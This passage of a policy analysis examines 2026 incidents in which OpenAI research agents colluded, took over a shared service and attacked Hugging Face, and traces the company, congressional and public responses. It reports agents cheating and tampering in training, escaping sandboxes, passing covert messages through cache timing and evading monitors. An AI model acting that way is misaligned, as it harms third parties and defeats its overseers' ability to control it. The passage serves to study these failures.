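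The suspicion about company narrative is harder to test, because METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, none of which asked how the behavior arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's fixes address the cause. OpenAI's wording also spreads the responsibility, since a warning "for the world" is partly about other companies' models. But the attack itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and outsiders read the agents' unedited reasoning. The episode was also embarrassing in ways that a publicity exercise would have avoided.

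Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on whether the term includes a temporary loss of oversight. From July 8 until July 19, nobody at OpenAI was supervising the message board or knew about the attack. Once staff looked, they could still stop the agents. They began shutting down the tests, disabled the parts of the service that carried the messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. This was much less severe than the permanent loss of control that people fear from a takeover.

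The attack is mixed evidence for the treacherous turn. Copies of the same model cooperated readily and rarely free-rode on each other's work, as Hubinger would have expected. But they did not wait for a good moment. Hundreds of them joined a conspicuous attack with little idea of what they would gain, and recorded what they were doing as they did it. They may have had little reason to wait, because each run would end within hours or days. A system that expected to last longer might have been more patient, so their haste is weak evidence of how such a system would behave.

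### Many failures in a few months

These incidents happened between April and July 2026, a period of fast progress, which supports the claim that a short run-up can produce plenty of failures. Where the circumstances are known, the failures arose while developers were training or testing models, without years of public use. Running many agents at once made up for the short time. Ten thousand agents running for a day add up to about 27 years of operation, and OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. The failures also depended on new abilities. Earlier models could not have found unknown security flaws and combined them into an attack on a well-defended company, however long people used them.

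Some of these incidents were found because people were looking harder. The researchers who found the wiki were searching for rogue agents, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites after the story broke. Similar traces from earlier models may have gone unnoticed, so nobody yet knows how sharply the rate of failures rose in 2026.

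The incidents are also not independent. The messages in training, the takeover of the shared service and the attack on Hugging Face involved closely related models at OpenAI, which found that training had rewarded the habits behind them. Although OpenAI treats the wiki as separate, it may have the same origin. If it does, most of the table describes one failure that occurred several times, and the number of distinct warnings is closer to two or three than to a dozen.

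## What companies, governments and the public did after the 2026 incidents

On July 20, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and immediately began restricting its own research. Three days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that cited the attack. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had changed how they test and train their models, and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced AI systems.

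### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's first steps. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for work that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. Its reaction two weeks earlier had been much weaker. It had opened a security incident over the agents' takeover of a shared service and then resumed its hacking tests.

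OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its agents had learned to cheat during this stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

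OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack, and the other was early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety framework. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down somewhat even without the attack.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules more directly address what went wrong in July. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from a small foothold at Hugging Face to broad control, so a response within an hour would probably have stopped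 them early. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

On August 31, Anthropic, which had disclosed three break-ins by its own models, described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted hacking tests run by outside organizations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The debate then shifted from security to the pace of AI development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in AI capability. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei.

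The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay before outsiders learn of a failure, since METR had only six days inside OpenAI to investigate the July attack. But the pledge does not itself slow any company down, and the two steps that would do so require rivals or governments to agree.

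### The second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, 33 days after the company had announced stronger controls to prevent such access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced a new pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

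The second pause was broader but shorter than the first. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares to the public this year. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

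OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can practice browsing. To test the new arrangement, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. They also found they could pass messages by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws and taught its monitors to look for attempts to collaborate.

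The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside groups METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review, found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

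OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out these practices as a permanent system, though the company can still change it at any time. The system includes sandboxes during research, alignment tests before internal use, and further safeguards before public release.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the ordinary pace of 16 to 18 points a year on Epoch's capability index, a complete stop of that length would set a company back a little over one point, and these pauses were only partial. They gave engineers time to repair specific faults but legislators and safety researchers almost no extra time.

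### What was already under way in government

Some official measures that look like responses to the attack began before it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release. Illinois signed its audit law before the breach was public. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry into AI companies before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. An official confirmed that inquiry to Reuters on September 30. Senator Josh Hawley's separate inquiry into OpenAI was about the breach.

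It is unclear when the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced models sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, was introduced. WLRN says July, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates a frontier AI bill of his to June. The act's original version would have required audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk".

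The AI Kill Switch Act did cite the attack. It would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. Work on a bill this detailed probably began earlier, so the attack may have had more to do with the bill's timing than with the idea for it.

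According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, an AI system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors, or pursued a goal its developer never intended. It could also do so if unintended AI conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to limit access or disable one ability. Disobeying a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

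### September in Washington

Members of Congress made more proposals in September, two of them before Amodei called for a slowdown. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, citing Hugging Face. The act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

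Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). They announced the plan on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

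Sanders's office gave the summer's incidents as the reason for the bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. The office also argued that companies had promised to stop if their systems became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI's pauses made that criticism less fair to it by the end of the month, though they were far shorter than the one Sanders wanted.

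None of these bills had much chance of passing before the November elections. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for AI safety legislation was essentially shut. The House had only that week left before a long recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

President Trump opposed any slowdown. On September 14 he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot, which is the reasoning in Tan's race model. He also agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. Like the nuclear reporting treaty after Chernobyl, this agreement came quickly and did not limit what either side could build.

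On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it mostly covers measures such as internal and external audits, while leaving room for later regulation. The company heads had asked for government involvement, but Trump preferred "self-policing". The accord looks like a response to the incidents and the September alarm, but it has no legal force.

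### After the election

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. House members from both parties also formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on what to do. But some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

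The bills became more specific too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposed by December 4. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main additional powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Fewest requirements; no binding federal safety standards |
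| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A license before any advanced model can go on release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and it also best matches Amodei's proposals. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming everyone voted. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

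By December, a scandal over advanced Nvidia chips reaching China had added to the pressure from the incidents. It angered both parties, and Senator Elizabeth Warren used it to argue that technology executives can't police themselves. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the 2026 incidents contributed.

The White House meanwhile began to turn the accord into specific demands. Its new Super Intelligence Force gave developers of the most advanced systems until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, so enforcing the deadline seems to depend mainly on political pressure.

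### What the polls show

Americans were worried about AI well before the 2026 incidents. In a July 2023 survey reported in Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), 72% preferred slowing AI down. The think tank behind that survey favors a cautious approach to AI, and the questions in later polls were different.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 18–21, 2023 (1,001 people) | Whether people would rather slow AI development down or speed it up | Slow down 72%, speed up 8% |
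| Reuters/Ipsos, four days ending September 20, 2026 (1,277 adults) | Whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

These figures do not show that the incidents made people more worried. Support for slowing down was lowest in a poll taken two months after the attack, but that poll offered people a different choice, and many said they weren't sure.

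Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words give better evidence of changes in opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about the same size, chance could produce a gap of nearly 4 points, so the 3-point rise may not be real. The August poll also came after the Hugging Face attack was public, so any real rise since then would have more to do with September's resignations, disclosures and calls for a slowdown than with the attack.

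The incidents may have changed how much attention people paid to AI more than they changed people's opinions of it. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But that question combined AI with data centers, which voters may dislike for their noise or electricity use. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers.

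Public support for controlling AI is broad but has limits. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), based on 2,051 adults surveyed from September 16 to 18, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many people therefore want both slower development and a lead over China, so politicians can cite public opinion in support of either goal.

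### The attack against the eight conditions

The table applies the eight conditions from *Warning shots for AI existential risk* to the attack on Hugging Face. The ratings are a judgment based on the events above and do not come from that essay.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened, as Hubinger's critic had expected. |
| Timely | Probably met | It came before decisive capabilities, though nobody knows by how much. |
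| Visceral | Mostly not met | No one died, and most people's daily lives went on as before. |
| Sudden | Partly met | The break-in took hours, but the related cases came out over several months. |
| Unexpected | Partly met | Experts had predicted agents that break out, but few people expected hundreds to cooperate. |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI accepted responsibility within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. |
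| Backlash | Partly met | Many people want a slowdown, but they already did, and the president opposes one. |
| Response available | Partly met | Lawmakers had bills within days but no majority to pass them. |

Nobody disputes that AI carried out the attack, so it meets the condition that a pandemic would probably fail. It is weakest on emotional force, which may be why it moved engineers and executives more than voters. People who run AI systems could see from the transcripts how little had kept the agents from a much worse outcome. For everyone else, it was a story about one technology company breaking into another.

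### How long the responses took

The lag from the break-in on July 11 depends mostly on whether a measure was voluntary.

| Measure | Date | Days since July 11 | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts risky research runs | About July 20 | About 9 | No |
| OpenAI announces new monitoring and isolation rules | August 18 | 38 | No |
| The United States and China agree to share information on AI dangers | By September 25 | 76 at most | No |
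| White House accord | September 29 | 80 | No |
| OpenAI resumes training without internet access | October 1 | 82 | No |
| Deadline for hiring external auditors | December 31 | 173 | Unclear |
| Federal law on frontier AI | None by December 4 | More than 146 | Yes, if Congress passes one |

Agents had begun leaving each other messages on May 12, 60 days before the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring rules came 98 days after the messages began, and its offline training came 142 days after. Even so, the voluntary responses were faster than most legal responses to disasters in other industries.

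A binding response could take years. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would not begin until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Trump signed it at the end of January 2027, which would be extraordinarily fast, most of it would apply from the end of July 2028. That would be more than 24 months after the attack, compared with a lag of 19 months after Three Mile Island. Those provisions would begin just too late if transformative AI arrived two years after the attack, while a three-year timeline would leave about a year to find out whether they worked.

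### Whether the measures address the cause

The July attack had several causes, and the measures taken so far address them unevenly.

| What went wrong | What has changed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating and tampering | OpenAI is changing its rewards to discourage both | Whether the models' habits have changed or they have only learned to avoid detection |
| Agents could reach the internet and other systems | Stronger isolation, then offline training | Outside reviewers have not verified all the fixes |
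| OpenAI did not monitor these tests | Alerts within about 30 minutes | Monitoring weakens if models learn to hide what they are doing |
| Staff who saw early signs did not alert the right people | The system now pages safety, security and research teams together | How well this works when alerts are frequent |
| The public learned late, or by accident | OpenAI has informed affected organizations; the revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting | Disclosure still depends largely on the companies |

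Of these measures, changing the rewards comes closest to addressing the cause of the problem, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. The September breach is some evidence that the August measures did not go far enough. However, OpenAI caught that breach itself, stopped the training run and changed its methods, whereas in May its staff had noticed similar behavior and carried on.

The Kill Switch Act deals with a different problem from the one OpenAI had in July. OpenAI was able to stop its agents as soon as it knew what they were doing, but it didn't know for nine days. The bill also might not cover the main model involved. It would apply only to systems that a company offers to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. The sponsors wrote the bill within days of the failure, so they may have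 missed facts that emerged weeks later. Their first statement named only GPT-5.6 Sol as the escaped OpenAI model.

The SAFE AI Act fits the July events better because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Its liability rule would make companies pay for harm their agents did to others, which resembles one of Tan's remedies for a race. But the act would bind American developers, and Tan's argument about two rival countries would still apply to China.

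### Did the warnings work?

On a favorable reading, the incidents worked as warnings within weeks. OpenAI interrupted its most valuable research, permanently gave up some computing power and withdrew a nearly finished product, though no law required it. The heads of rival companies publicly agreed that progress should slow, which would have seemed very unlikely a year earlier. Hashim and colleagues point out that politicians who had only vague intentions in the summer had produced concrete bills by December. The case for smooth scaling predicts this kind of quick learning from one generation of systems to the next.

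On an unfavorable reading, the companies made promises that nobody can enforce. OpenAI set the length of its own pauses, decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and restarted training before outside reviewers had verified all the fixes. The accord relies on competing companies to cooperate. The president, who would have to sign any law, thinks the danger is a hoax, and the public was already asking for restraint before the incidents.

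The evidence supports the first reading for problems that a company has its own reasons to fix. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own network, so it would want better containment even if it had no interest in AI safety. The evidence better supports the second reading where restraint would make a company lose its position to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access, which puts them at little disadvantage to their rivals, but neither has published a commitment to stay below a given level of capability until someone else confirms that its systems are safe.
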